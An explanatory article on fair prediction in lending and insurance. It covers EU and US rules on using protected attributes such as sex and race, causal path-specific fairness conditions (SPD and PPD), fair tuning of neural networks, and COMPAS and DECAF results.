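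Sequential prediction meets some of these conditions more easily than others. The lender has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Omitted-variable bias is a good argument for keeping race in the data, but it doesn't rule out fitting the models on anonymised records that include race. The lender also has to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. This is easy at first, because the finished formula doesn't contain A, but it becomes a problem if the lender wants to refit the model a year later. The lender is also not allowed to pass the data to other parties, which makes it harder to hire an outside firm to fit the models.

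Using the permission is mostly voluntary. Under the article, extending it to other companies creates no duty to look for bias. The Omnibus also postponed the duties on high-risk systems such as credit scoring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The legislators wanted the permission to be available earlier so that companies could prepare.

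In a joint opinion in January 2026, which the National Law Review summarised, Europe's data protection authorities recommended that the wider permission be clearly limited in scope and subject to robust safeguards. The rules may change again, because a companion proposal, the Data Omnibus, would amend EU privacy law, according to the European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026).

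European insurers already have to separate collecting an attribute from pricing by it. In its 2011 Test-Achats judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ended the exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment allow insurers to keep collecting customers' sex and using it internally, for example to set reserves, as long as it doesn't affect individual premiums. Averaging sex out of a price is close to what those guidelines describe.

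### American law on credit and insurance

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex. Mortgages are the main exception. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.5*, another federal rule generally requires mortgage lenders to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance. Mortgage lenders already hold the data that the method needs, but credit card companies usually don't.

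A lender that has the data may still not be allowed to train a model on them, because Regulation B has separate rules for gathering information and for using it. The rule on use prohibits a creditor from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless the law permits or requires it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

There is also less reason to take the risk now. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (April 2026) announced that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The Bureau argues that the statute lacks the effects-based wording the Supreme Court relied on in employment and housing cases. For almost 50 years, regulators had taken the opposite view, based on committee reports from the 1970s. The Supreme Court has never ruled on this question.

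The rule took effect on 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that it keeps the bans on treating applicants differently and on intentionally using proxies, and that state law or the Fair Housing Act may still impose liability for disparate impact. The October lawsuit that Rouzer reported is the second against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

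The combination is bad for sequential prediction. A lender that lets the pay gap affect its loan terms faces less federal pressure to stop, while a lender that trains on sex to remove the gap still has to worry about the ban on considering sex. The rule also prohibits some special purpose credit programmes, which had let lenders consider such characteristics openly.

American insurance law is mostly state law and varies widely. Many states let car insurers charge men and women different premiums, but California has barred this since 2019. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to test whether their algorithms and outside data discriminate unfairly by race, sex and other characteristics. Insurers rarely ask customers about their race, so they usually have to infer it to run these tests.

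### Whether training with the attribute is unequal treatment

Some people would object to the method even where the data are available, because using sex to build the model changes applicants' scores. If the lender left sex out of both models, its formula would be 18 + 2.5Z. With sex included and then averaged out, the formula is 22.5 + 2Z. The score of an applicant with 12 years of experience drops from 48 to 46.5, and that of an applicant with 6 years rises from 33 to 34.5. On average, women gain half a point and men lose half a point. A man who falls below the cut-off as a result could say that he was refused a loan because the lender took sex into account.

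The Ricci case gives this objection some legal weight. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost no Black candidates would have been promoted, and the Supreme Court held that discarding the results for that reason was disparate treatment. The Court left an exception for employers with strong evidence that they would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A lender arguing for the same exception by analogy would find little support in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as the CFPB now reads it.

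The reply is that the finished model treats men and women identically. It gives applicants with the same experience the same score, and the lender doesn't need to know their sex. The lender also sets its formula before the applicants arrive, unlike New Haven, which discarded exam results after seeing who had passed.

The model that leaves sex out is also less blind to it than it seems. Its slope of 2.5 points per year of experience includes 2 points for the experience itself and half a point that arises because experienced applicants are more often men. The man in the objection would be asking for that half-point back. A lender that knows why the half-point is there and keeps it may even be closer to intentionally using a proxy for sex, which the law still forbids.

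This reply answers the objection about fairness better than the one about the statute. "Any aspect of a credit transaction" could include building a scoring model, or it could cover only what happens once someone applies. Grabowicz and colleagues expect legal systems to consider a developer's intentions and reasoning, and so to be lenient towards someone who made an honest attempt to remove discrimination. That seems a reasonable hope, but a bank's lawyers may want more certainty. The reply also covers only predictors that ignore the applicant's own attribute. It doesn't cover a corrected mediator, which adds different amounts to men's and women's salaries, so the lender would have to use each new applicant's sex openly.

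### Missing and inferred attributes

If only some past borrowers reported their sex, the lender can fit the models on those who did and apply them to everyone. This works if salary depends on sex and experience in the same way among people who answered and people who didn't. If badly paid women are especially likely to leave the question blank, for example, the lender will underestimate the pay gap and leave part of it in the predictions.

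When a mortgage applicant declines to give their race and sex, the CFPB requires the lender to record them as far as possible from the applicant's appearance or surname. Even a small share of wrong guesses can bring back much of the bias that comes from leaving the attribute out. If the wrong sex is recorded for a random 10% of people in the salary example, the regression estimates a pay gap of about $4,400 instead of $6,000, and a slope on experience of 2.25. The slope was 2.6 when sex was left out altogether, so mislabeling 10% of people brings back about 40% of the bias in the slope.

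A lender can avoid this loss by using probabilities in place of guesses. If p is the probability that someone is a woman, given her first name and experience, then

E[W | Z, name] = 30 + 2Z − 6p

and a regression on Z and p recovers the right coefficients. The probabilities have to be accurate, and the name must be related to salary only through sex and experience. First names may come close to meeting that condition for sex. Addresses, which analysts often use to infer race, probably don't, since where people live is related to what they earn in other ways. Nor can the lender calculate p from experience alone. In a linear model, p would then be a straight-line function of Z, and the regression could not tell the two apart.

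Random errors in the protected attribute are less harmful if the lender knows how often they occur. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* studies "privatized" attributes, which are based on this idea. A customer might report the true answer with a known probability and a random one otherwise, so nobody can be sure of any individual's true attribute. An analyst can still use the known error rate to estimate the average difference between groups, but needs more data to reach the same precision.

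The GDPR's restrictions on special categories of data still apply when a European lender infers applicants' race instead of asking for it. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the restrictions extend to data that reveal these categories indirectly, so a lender needs much the same justification to hold inferred data on race as to hold applicants' own answers.

A lender with no data on sex could still estimate the first step from a national labour survey. Many of these surveys record sex, salary and some measure of experience, and the resulting salary equation would work if the lender's applicants resemble the workers surveyed. In the example, if the lender used the correct fitted salary, 27 + 2Z, and an outcome model that leaves out sex, the gap between men's and women's average predictions would be about 4.3 points. The gap is 5 points when both models leave out sex and 4 when both include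 it.

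## When a fair predictor exists: the no-interaction conditions

A lender that averages out sex mispredicts salaries when the pay gap grows with experience. In the earlier example, employers paid men an extra $2,000 for each year of experience and women an extra $1,400, so any fitted salary that ignores sex gets the value of a year wrong for at least one group. Sex and experience *interact*, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Edström and colleagues define one requirement for the paths that a fair predictor must close and another for the paths it must preserve, and work out when interactions like this make it impossible to meet both.

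### The two requirements

Both requirements concern derivatives. The derivative of salary with respect to experience, for example, is the rate at which salary rises with experience when salary's other causes stay fixed. Edström and colleagues chose derivatives to handle attributes such as age. Comparing every pair of ages from 18 to 75 would take 1,653 comparisons, while a derivative needs only one calculation at each age. For discrete attributes such as sex, they recommend using the difference between groups instead.

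*Statistical parity in derivatives* (SPD) applies to a disallowed path. Write the path as A = V₁ → V₂ → … → Vₙ = Ŷ, and let fₖ be the equation that gives Vₖ in the predictor. SPD requires that

∂f₂/∂V₁ × ∂f₃/∂V₂ × … × ∂fₙ/∂Vₙ₋₁ = 0

for all values of the protected attribute and the background noise. By the chain rule of calculus, this product is the rate at which the prediction responds to A along the path. Each disallowed path has to meet the requirement separately, so a penalty along one path can't cancel an advantage along another, as it can under ordinary statistical parity.

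*Predictive parity in derivatives* (PPD) applies to an allowed path. For every arrow Vₖ₋₁ → Vₖ on the path, it requires that

∂E[V̂ₖ | direct causes] / ∂V̂ₖ₋₁ = ∂E[Vₖ | direct causes] / ∂Vₖ₋₁

where E stands for the mean. The left side describes the predictor and the right side describes the data, and the two must agree at every combination of values of the direct causes. PPD is stricter than a requirement that the whole path carry the right effect. A predictor that doubled the effect of experience on salary and halved the effect of salary on repayment would get the product right and still fail.

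The sequential predictor from the salary example, Ŵ = 27 + 2Z and Ŷ = 9 + 0.5Ŵ + Z, satisfies both SPD and PPD. Along the path from sex through salary, the product of the slopes is 0 × 0.5 = 0. The slopes on the allowed paths are 2, 0.5 and 1, the same as in the equations that generated the data. Leaving sex out of the salary regression also satisfies SPD, because the formula then doesn't contain sex, but the estimated effect of a year of experience on salary becomes $2,600 instead of $2,000. Omitted-variable bias therefore violates PPD, and a test that checks only for the influence of sex would not detect it.

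### The condition for a direct path

Suppose that the direct path A → Y is disallowed and Z → Y is allowed. Theorem 1 of Edström and colleagues states that a predictor can satisfy SPD on the first and PPD on the second if and only if

∂²E[Y | A, Z, …] / ∂Z∂A = 0

where the dots stand for any other direct causes of Y. This mixed second derivative is the rate at which the slope on Z changes as A changes. If it is zero everywhere, a year of experience has the same effect on the mean outcome whatever the protected attribute.

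To prove this, suppose first that some predictor Ŷ meets both requirements. By SPD, its derivative with respect to A is zero everywhere, so its slope on Z can't vary with A. By PPD, that slope equals the slope of the mean outcome on Z. So the mean outcome's slope on Z can't vary with A, which is the condition.

Now suppose that the condition holds. The mean outcome then splits into two parts,

E[Y | A, Z, …] = g(Z, …) + h(A, …)

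with no term that contains both A and Z. Fix A at any constant c and predict Ŷ = g(Z, …) + h(c, …). This predictor doesn't respond to A, and its slope on Z is the slope of g, which is also the slope of the mean outcome. Averaging out the protected attribute works equally well, because it only replaces h(c, …) with an average of h.

To see how an interaction prevents this, suppose the loan officers who compiled the repayment scores marked women down by more the more experience they had:

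Y = 10 + 0.5W + Z − 0.2AZ + noise

At a given salary, each year of experience adds 1 point for a man and 0.8 for a woman. A predictor must use the applicant's sex to reproduce both slopes, but using it violates SPD. More data or a more flexible model would not help, because the two requirements contradict each other.

Edström and colleagues call the condition a strong assumption in practice. A lender can check it by adding an AZ term to the regression, but interactions are hard to estimate precisely. With equal numbers of men and women and a similar spread of experience, the standard error of the difference between their slopes is twice that of a single slope fitted to everyone. A lender may therefore find no significant interaction because it has too few borrowers to detect one.

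For yes-or-no outcomes, whether the condition holds also depends on the scale. The mean of such an outcome is a probability, but the usual model, logistic regression, adds up effects on the log-odds. Suppose an applicant in one group has a 12% chance of default, and some input raises the log-odds by 1, which increases the risk to 27%. If membership of the other group also adds 1 to the log-odds, the same input raises the risk there from 27% to 50%. Group and input don't interact in the log-odds, but in probabilities the input adds 15 percentage points for one group and 23 for the other. A lender could satisfy both requirements for a score in log-odds and fail them after converting it into probabilities.

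### The condition for an indirect path

As the salary example showed, a lender can close an indirect path at either the mediator or the outcome. Proposition 3 in the paper generalises this. For one disallowed path and one allowed path, a fair predictor exists if at least one variable V after A on the disallowed path satisfies either of these conditions:

- V is not on the allowed path.
- V is on both paths, and the mixed second derivative of its mean is zero with respect to the two variables that come just before it, one on each path.

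If V is off the allowed path, the lender can generate a version of V that doesn't respond to the disallowed influence, without changing the equations on the allowed path. If V is on both paths, the argument for Theorem 1 applies with V in place of Y. Once one arrow on the disallowed path has a derivative of zero, the product of the derivatives along that path is zero, whatever the later equations are.

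Edström and colleagues give only an outline of this proof, and the statement needs one more condition. Return to the smaller rises for women:

W = 30 + 2Z − 0.6AZ + noise

Y = 0.5W + Z + noise

The disallowed path is A → W → Y and the allowed path is Z → W → Y. Salary fails the condition because its mixed derivative is −0.6. But both paths reach the outcome through salary, so the mixed derivative there is the second derivative of Y with respect to W, which is zero because the equation is linear. Read literally, the proposition then guarantees a fair predictor, but a formula without random noise can't be one. PPD requires the fitted salary to rise by 2 a year for men and 1.4 for women, and the outcome model to keep its slope of 0.5 on salary, so sex would still affect the prediction through salary. The proposition holds only if the two paths reach V through different arrows, as they do in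 Theorem 1.

The proposition also deals with one allowed path at a time, whereas the loan diagram has two, Z → Y and Z → W → Y. If salary and experience don't interact in the outcome, the lender could block the disallowed path and preserve Z → Y by making the outcome model ignore salary, but this would also remove Z → W → Y. Intervening at salary preserves both allowed paths if sex and experience don't interact in the salary equation.

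A lender can sometimes remove an interaction by measuring the mediator on a different scale. If men with Z years of experience earn 30 + 2Z thousand dollars on average, and employers pay women 10% less at every level of experience, each extra year adds $2,000 to men's average salary and $1,800 to women's. The condition fails for salary but holds for log salary, because a 10% gap is the same difference in logarithms at every level. The lender can fit a model of log salary, average out sex, and use the result in an outcome model that takes log salary as its input.

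This satisfies both requirements but doesn't determine how much a year of experience should count. With equal weights on men and women, the fitted salary rises by about $1,900 with each year of experience. If the lender treated everyone as a man, the fitted salary would rise by $2,000. Both versions have the correct slope in logarithms, so the lender still has to choose a reference, as it did in dollars.

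### An example where only the mediator model works

Edström and colleagues illustrate sequential prediction with the equations introduced earlier,

W = aA + bZ + noise

Y = cA + dWZ + noise

where A has a mean of zero, and A and Z are correlated. The direct path A → Y and the path A → W → Y are disallowed, and the paths from Z are allowed. The direct path causes no difficulty, because cA is a separate term that the lender can delete. For the path through salary, the relevant derivative in the outcome model is

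∂²E[Y | A, W, Z] / ∂Z∂W = d

which isn't zero, so the outcome model fails the condition. In the mediator model, the corresponding derivative is

∂²E[W | A, Z] / ∂Z∂A = 0

so the condition holds there. The sequential predictor, Ŵ = bZ and Ŷ = dŴZ, therefore meets both requirements:

| Path | Requirement | Slopes in the predictor | Slopes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → Y | SPD | 0 | c |
| A → W → Y | SPD | 0, then dZ | a, then dZ |
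| Z → W → Y | PPD | b, then dZ | b, then dZ |
| Z → Y | PPD | dŴ | dW |

The appendix has two slips that don't affect the conclusion but could confuse anyone checking it. It gives the slope for Z → Y as a separate coefficient for Z, but the outcome equation has no such term, and the correct slope is d times salary, as in the table. In the check of the mediator model, it lists A → W as both the disallowed and the allowed path, but the allowed path should be Z → W.

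### What the requirements leave open

The last row of the table, which compares dŴ with dW, is a match under PPD because PPD compares equations, and both equations have a slope of 40d when salary is 40. But the predictor doesn't use the applicant's actual salary, so an interaction makes its response to experience wrong for most individuals.

Let A be ½ for women and −½ for men, with a = −6, b = 4 and d = 0.05. At 10 years of experience, the fitted salary is 40, and women typically earn 37. The prediction rises with experience by 0.05 × 40 = 2 points a year directly, plus 2 points through salary. For a woman who earns 45, repayment rises by 2.25 points a year directly and 2 through salary, so the prediction understates the effect of her experience. For a woman who earns the typical 37, the direct rate is 1.85, so the prediction slightly overstates the effect.

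The difference between the actual and predicted rates is d(aA + U), where U is the noise in the salary equation, or how far a person's salary departs from what is typical for their sex and experience. The lender wanted to remove only the daA term, but also loses the dU term, which contains information about the person.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate if all four coefficients equal 1. In the appendix, A and Z each have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, and each noise term has a variance of 1. The sequential predictor is then Ŷ = Z², and its error is

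Y − Ŷ = A + AZ + UZ + noise

The mean squared error is 2 + 6 + 2 + 1 = 11, compared with 1 for a model that uses everything. Of the additional 10, 8 come from the lender's decision to disallow the two paths from A, and 2 come from discarding U. The predictions are also too low by 1 on average, because A and Z are positively correlated, so their product has a mean of 1. In the linear salary example, the predictions had the same mean as the data, but an interaction can make the two means differ even when both derivative requirements hold.

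Since the requirements constrain only slopes, the lender could also add any constant k to the fitted salary:

Ŷ = d(bZ + k)Z

Both requirements still hold. In a linear outcome model, the constant would shift every score equally, but here it changes how much experience affects the score. At 10 years of experience, the prediction rises at a rate of 4.15 points a year instead of 4 if k is 3, which treats everyone as a man. The rate is 54 points a year if k is 1,000, which adds a million dollars to everyone's fitted salary. Neither SPD nor PPD rules this out, so the lender has to choose a sensible reference value on other grounds.

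The requirements are also met when experience has no effect on salary and every fitted salary is 47, as in the earlier case. The only allowed path is then Z → Y, which doesn't pass through salary, so a fair predictor exists by Proposition 3, for example Ŷ = 47dZ. If experience affects salary and Z → W → Y is an allowed path, a constant fitted salary doesn't meet the requirements, because its slope on experience is 0 instead of b.

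Two predictors can also make identical predictions when only one of them satisfies PPD. In this example, a single regression of Y on A and Z, with A averaged out, gives the same formula as the sequential predictor, so an applicant could not tell which one the lender had used. But the regression has no salary variable, so it can't reproduce the arrows into and out of salary that PPD requires.

### Derivatives compared with average differences

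The requirements that Plečko and Bareinboim proposed are similar but easier to meet. They use *contrasts*, which are differences between the mean outcomes under two settings. A contrast might compare men's average score as things stand with the average they would have if sex changed along only one path. In these terms, their rule that an allowed path should carry the same effect in the prediction as in the world becomes

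E[Ŷ(C₁) | G] − E[Ŷ(C₀) | G] = E[Y(C₁) | G] − E[Y(C₀) | G]

where C₀ and C₁ are the two settings and G is the group over which one averages.

Plečko and Bareinboim state that a predictor meeting these conditions exists for any choice of allowed paths, and they need no assumption about interactions. Their predictor is the function of A, Z and W that minimizes squared error subject to the conditions on the contrasts. They write out the proof for the case where every path is allowed. In that case, an ordinary accurate model already meets the conditions because it reproduces all the effects in the data. For a disallowed path, they replace the constraint with one that sets that path's effect to zero.

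They don't need the no-interaction condition because each contrast is a single average. Suppose a predictor adds 2 points to the scores of women with little experience and subtracts 2 points from the scores of women with a lot. If half the men fall into each experience category, the average direct effect among men is zero, and the predictor passes. Yet it uses everyone's sex, and it penalizes experienced women for being women, which a fairness rule should prevent. The predictor fails SPD because sex affects individual scores. SPD is stricter and protects individuals better, but sometimes no predictor can satisfy both SPD and PPD.

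Edström and colleagues prove two links between the approaches. First, if a predictor satisfies SPD along every directed path from A, its direct and indirect contrasts are zero for any two values of the attribute. This result doesn't cover spurious differences. Second, PPD implies matching contrasts on an allowed path, given fixed values of the outcome's direct causes and no hidden common causes. This second result applies only if the outcome is the sole variable the predictor generates, so it doesn't cover a sequential predictor, which also generates the mediator.

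In the product example, the direct effect of gaining t years of experience for a given applicant is dWt in the data and dŴt in the predictor. These differ unless the applicant's salary W equals the fitted salary Ŵ. Averaging over all women removes the individual deviations but not the pay gap, so the average effects still differ even though the predictor satisfies PPD.

### Fair tuning

A lender that has to learn the equations from data can use *fair tuning* with neural networks. The method needs a causal diagram but no assumptions about the form of the equations, and it has four steps:

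1. Train an ordinary network to predict the outcome from all its direct causes, including the protected attribute.
2. Copy the network. The copy starts with the right predictions and the right slopes on the allowed inputs, as far as the original learned them.
3. Use the diagram to mark which inputs lie on disallowed paths and which on allowed ones.
4. Continue training the copy to minimise a new loss.

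With squared error, the new loss is

mean of (Ŷ − Ŷ₀)² + λ₁ × |slopes on disallowed inputs| + λ₂ × |changes in slopes on allowed inputs|

where Ŷ₀ is the original network's prediction. The second term penalises violations of SPD and the third penalises violations of PPD. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each matters. If the no-interaction condition holds, the copy can bring both penalties close to zero at once. If it doesn't, the user has to decide which violation is worse.

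The first term keeps the copy's predictions close to the original network's, which avoids fitting the noise in the outcomes a second time. It also discourages the arbitrary constants that SPD and PPD permit, since a large constant would move the predictions away from the original ones. However, the PPD penalty uses the original network's slopes in place of the true ones, so if that network's estimate of the effect of experience is wrong, tuning preserves the error.

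The network must also be twice differentiable, because training adjusts its weights according to how they affect the slopes. Edström and colleagues therefore use a smooth activation function. The extra calculations slow each training step, but the time still grows linearly with the number of people, inputs and neurons.

To build a sequential predictor, the lender tunes two networks. The first predicts salary, with A → W disallowed and Z → W allowed. The second predicts repayment, with A → Y disallowed and both W → Y and Z → Y allowed.

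Tuning penalises the response to A but may not eliminate it, so both networks may still respond to A. If sex still changes the predicted salary by $500, and each $1,000 of salary adds half a point to the predicted outcome, then sex changes that outcome by a quarter of a point through salary. The lender could remove the remaining influence by entering the same value of A for everyone in both finished networks, but if the networks contain interactions, this would also change their slopes on experience.

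### Simulations of direct paths

Edström and colleagues first tested fair tuning in the linear and multiplicative simulations mentioned earlier, where they disallowed only the direct path from A to the outcome. With permitted inputs Z₁ and Z₂, the two equations were

Y = −A + Z₁ + Z₂ + noise

Y = A × Z₁ × Z₂ + noise

The linear equation meets the condition in Theorem 1, but the multiplicative one doesn't. For each equation, the experiment used 500 replicates at each of six noise levels, with 1,000 cases for training and another 1,000 for testing. It compared fair tuning with the original network, a network tuned only for SPD, and a network in which A was replaced with its mean.

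Larger penalties reduced violations of both SPD and PPD in the linear simulation, but only of SPD in the multiplicative one. To check that this pattern didn't depend on a few choices of λ₁ and λ₂, Edström and colleagues tried 1,024 combinations on noise-free data. The best combinations brought both violations close to zero in the linear simulation, but none did in the multiplicative one, as expected from the theorem.

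Fair tuning predicted the multiplicative outcome better than tuning for SPD alone, but partly because it left in some of A's influence. In the linear simulation, tuning for SPD alone predicted better because it relied on proxies, so in both cases the less fair predictor had the smaller error.

### Results on COMPAS

The second test used the COMPAS data on whether defendants reoffended within two years. About 47% of the defendants in the test's dataset did. Edström and colleagues treated race, sex and age as protected attributes. They disallowed the direct paths from these attributes to reoffending, but allowed the paths through prior offences and the degree of the charge. They repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the original one. The table gives the averages. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender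 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

| Predictor | Accuracy | AUC | SPD loss | PPD loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Fair tuning, λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Fair tuning, λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Tuning for SPD only, λ₁ = 10 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Protected attributes fixed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

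With equal weights, fair tuning removed nine tenths of the SPD loss and changed the allowed slopes only slightly. It also lowered accuracy by 3 points. Predicting that nobody will reoffend, which requires no inputs, would be right 53% of the time. The original network beat that by 16 points and the tuned one by 13, so fair tuning lost about a fifth of the accuracy gained by using the inputs.

The PPD loss measures departures from the original network's slopes, so that network's own loss is zero by construction. If the network had no interactions between the protected attributes and the allowed inputs, fixing the protected attributes would leave its other slopes unchanged, and the PPD loss in the last row would also be zero. It is 0.34, so the original network had learned such interactions. Some of them may come from fitting noise, but the condition in Theorem 1 still didn't hold for the model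 that Edström and colleagues were tuning.

They also checked whether small derivatives meant small differences between groups. Race and sex are binary in the data, so they switched each defendant's recorded race or sex and measured the average change in the log-odds. For the version with equal weights, the SPD loss for sex was 0.01, but switching sex changed the log-odds by 0.11 on average. A network can be nearly flat at 0 and at 1 and still rise in between, which a penalty on the slopes at those two points doesn't detect.

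A change of 0.11 in the log-odds is less than 3 percentage points for someone whose risk is near 50%. The original network's figure was 0.38, so tuning had removed most of the difference, though much less than the derivative suggested. The 95% bootstrap interval ran from 0.01 to 0.38, and at the upper end tuning had barely reduced the difference for sex. In the versions with little or no weight on PPD, the differences between groups rounded to zero. Edström and colleagues advise users who care about contrasts to penalise them directly, which would suit the loan example because sex is binary there too.

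None of these experiments tests the chain of two networks that a sequential predictor needs. Edström and colleagues say their public code contains examples and reproduces the simulation study. The lead author's Umeå University staff page, *Filip Edström*, lists no follow-up on sequential prediction.

### An indirect path in the same data

Plečko and Bareinboim blocked an indirect path in the COMPAS data, using contrasts and a different method. They imagined a court that disallowed both the direct effect of race and its effect through juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but allowed differences due to age and sex. Edström and colleagues instead treated prior offences as a business necessity in the same data.

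In the predictions of Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, changing a White defendant's race would have raised the predicted risk by 6 percentage points directly and 7.7 points through the mediators. But in actual reoffending, the direct effect was indistinguishable from zero, and the indirect effect was 5.1 points.

Plečko and Bareinboim then built a new predictor with *fairadapt*, a software package that adjusts the data to remove unwanted effects. The direct and indirect effects in its predictions were 0.7 and 0.3 points in size, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference due to age and sex was 2.8 points, close enough to the 3.2-point difference in the outcomes to pass the test for an allowed path.

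This is evidence that a predictor can close an indirect path in real data while keeping an allowed difference, at least on average. It doesn't test fitted mediators, because fairadapt adjusts people's observed values instead of replacing them with predictions from permitted inputs. The averages also don't show whether race still raised some defendants' scores and lowered others', the possibility SPD was designed to exclude.

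## What two steps add to a single regression

In the salary example, the lender could get the same predictions without knowing anyone's salary. The fitted salary, 27 + 2Z, depends only on experience, so the sequential prediction, 22.5 + 2Z, does too. A lender that regressed repayment on sex and experience, and then averaged out sex, would get the same formula.

### When one regression gives the same answer

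To see why, substitute the salary equation into the outcome equation:

Y = 10 + 0.5(30 + 2Z − 6A + noise) + Z − 2A + noise

Y = 25 + 2Z − 5A + noise

Setting A to its mean of 0.5 gives 22.5 + 2Z. With least squares, the two methods agree exactly even in a small sample if the lender fits every regression to the same people and includes A and Z in each. Leaving salary out of the outcome regression raises the coefficient on experience by 0.5 × 2, the effect of salary times the extra salary for each year of experience. The sequential predictor adds the same amount through the fitted salary.

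This weakens one of Edström and colleagues' two reasons for using sequential prediction, which is that a variable on a disallowed path may predict the outcome too well to discard. In the linear case, the lender would gain nothing by modelling salary, even if salary predicted repayment very well.

The equivalence holds if the outcome is linear in salary, with the same slope for men and women, and the lender wants to remove all of A's influence except what passes through permitted inputs. Experience can enter both equations nonlinearly, or change the slope on salary, provided the single regression is flexible enough to fit these relationships.

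The two methods give different answers when the slope on salary depends on sex. If $1,000 of salary added 0.5 points to a man's score but only 0.4 to a woman's, the single regression would predict a score of 44.1 for someone with 12 years of experience, and the sequential predictor would predict 43.95. The single regression averages the men's and women's typical scores, each based on that group's own salaries and slope, while the sequential predictor combines an average salary with an average slope. The difference is small, and the no-interaction conditions fail in this case anyway.

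The second step matters more when the lender wants to keep part of A's influence. The single regression shows that women score 5 points lower than equally experienced men, but not that 3 of those points come through salary. Suppose the attribute were age, with the same effects, and the lender considered its direct effect legitimate. The lender would then need separate equations for salary and repayment to remove the 3 points and keep the other 2.

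Two steps can also give more precise estimates if the causal diagram has no arrow directly from experience to repayment, meaning that experience affects repayment only through salary. The lender can then leave experience out of the outcome model and multiply the estimated slope of salary on experience by that of repayment on salary. If the noise in salary and the noise in repayment each have a standard deviation of 4, the sampling variance of the estimated effect of a year's experience is 40% lower than with the single regression, about the same reduction as the lender would get from two-thirds more borrowers. But if experience also affects repayment directly, the estimate will be biased.

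### Permitted inputs downstream of the mediator

As in the earlier savings example, part of the pay gap still reaches the predictions if the lender uses a fitted salary but observed savings. To measure how much, let L stand for savings in thousands of dollars, and suppose that

L = 0.4W + noise

Y = 10 + 0.4W + 0.25L + Z − 2A + noise

An extra $1,000 of salary still adds 0.5 points to the repayment score, 0.4 directly and 0.1 through savings. The table shows a woman and a man, each with 12 years of experience and a salary and savings typical for their sex.

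| | Woman | Man | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed savings | 19.2 | 21.6 | 2.4 |
| Savings regenerated from the fitted salary | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 |
| Prediction from fitted salary and observed savings | 46.2 | 46.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction from fitted salary and regenerated savings | 46.5 | 46.5 | 0 |

With observed savings, a fifth of the 3-point gap remains. The lender can close it by calculating L̂ = 0.4Ŵ and using that instead.

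Dropping salary while keeping savings would be worse, because savings would then act as a proxy for salary. If the noise in savings has a standard deviation of 1.6, the coefficient on savings rises from 0.25 to 0.75 when the lender drops salary from the outcome model. The gap between equally experienced men and women is then 0.75 × 2.4 = 1.8 points, three times as large as with fitted salary and observed savings.

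*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* makes the same point about methods that constrain a model during training. A lender could force the coefficient on sex to be zero in both the salary and outcome equations, yet an applicant's observed savings would still reflect the salary that a real employer paid. The paper also describes a fix that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, which uses observed salary and savings but changes the coefficient on salary to cancel its influence through savings. Here that coefficient would be −0.25 × 0.4 = −0.1. The woman's salary then subtracts 4.8 points and her savings add 4.8. For the man, both figures are 5.4. This removes the effect of the pay gap, but it also removes all other information about repayment that salary provides, including the part due to experience.

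If savings depend only on salary, the regenerated value is another function of experience, and a regression of repayment on sex and experience would again give 22.5 + 2Z. That regression is no longer enough if sex also affects savings along an allowed path. Suppose women save $1,000 more than men on the same salary, and the lender sees this as a choice that should count in their favour. The regenerated savings are then

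L̂ = 0.4Ŵ + A

and women gain a quarter of a point. Grabowicz and colleagues treat their second mediator in the same way. In a single regression, the quarter-point would disappear into a coefficient of −4.75 on sex.

Regenerating savings also discards information about how thrifty an applicant is at a given salary, which is unrelated to the pay gap. A corrected mediator would keep that information.

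### Separate data and separate checks

To run the single regression, the lender needs data on sex, experience and repayment for the same people. Two steps can work without a dataset that combines all three, because the lender can take the salary equation from a labour survey and fit the outcome model to its own records of experience, salary and repayment. Those records don't need to include sex if men and women with the same salary and experience repay equally well.

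The lender can also update the two equations at different times. Repayment data may take years to collect, but salary data come out much sooner. If employers start paying more for experience, the lender can refit the salary equation on this year's survey and keep the outcome equation, as long as salary still affects repayment as before. With a single regression, the lender would have to wait for new loans to mature.

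Separate equations are also easier to check. A reviewer can compare the $6,000 pay gap and $2,000 per year of experience in the lender's salary model with national statistics, or object that one of the permitted inputs is itself a product of discrimination. In the single regression, a year of experience adds 2 points, and the reviewer can't see that half of this depends on how employers set pay.

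*TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthetic data generator with similar advantages. The generator learns one equation for each column of a table and produces the columns in causal order. Jacob and colleagues promote the explicit equations as a tool for fairness audits. The generator is also up to 583 times faster than those that rely on diffusion models alone.

### Generating data in causal order

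The idea of generating variables in causal order and removing selected arrows is older than the name "fair sequential prediction". *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) used it to make fair synthetic datasets for others to train models on. DECAF is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces artificial records, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. DECAF's generator has a separate small network for each variable, which takes as input the generated values of that variable's direct causes and some random noise.

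The user can remove an arrow after training by giving one of these networks a substitute value. For A → W, the salary network receives a randomly drawn sex, while the artificial person keeps their original sex everywhere else. The same system can therefore produce datasets for different definitions of fairness without retraining.

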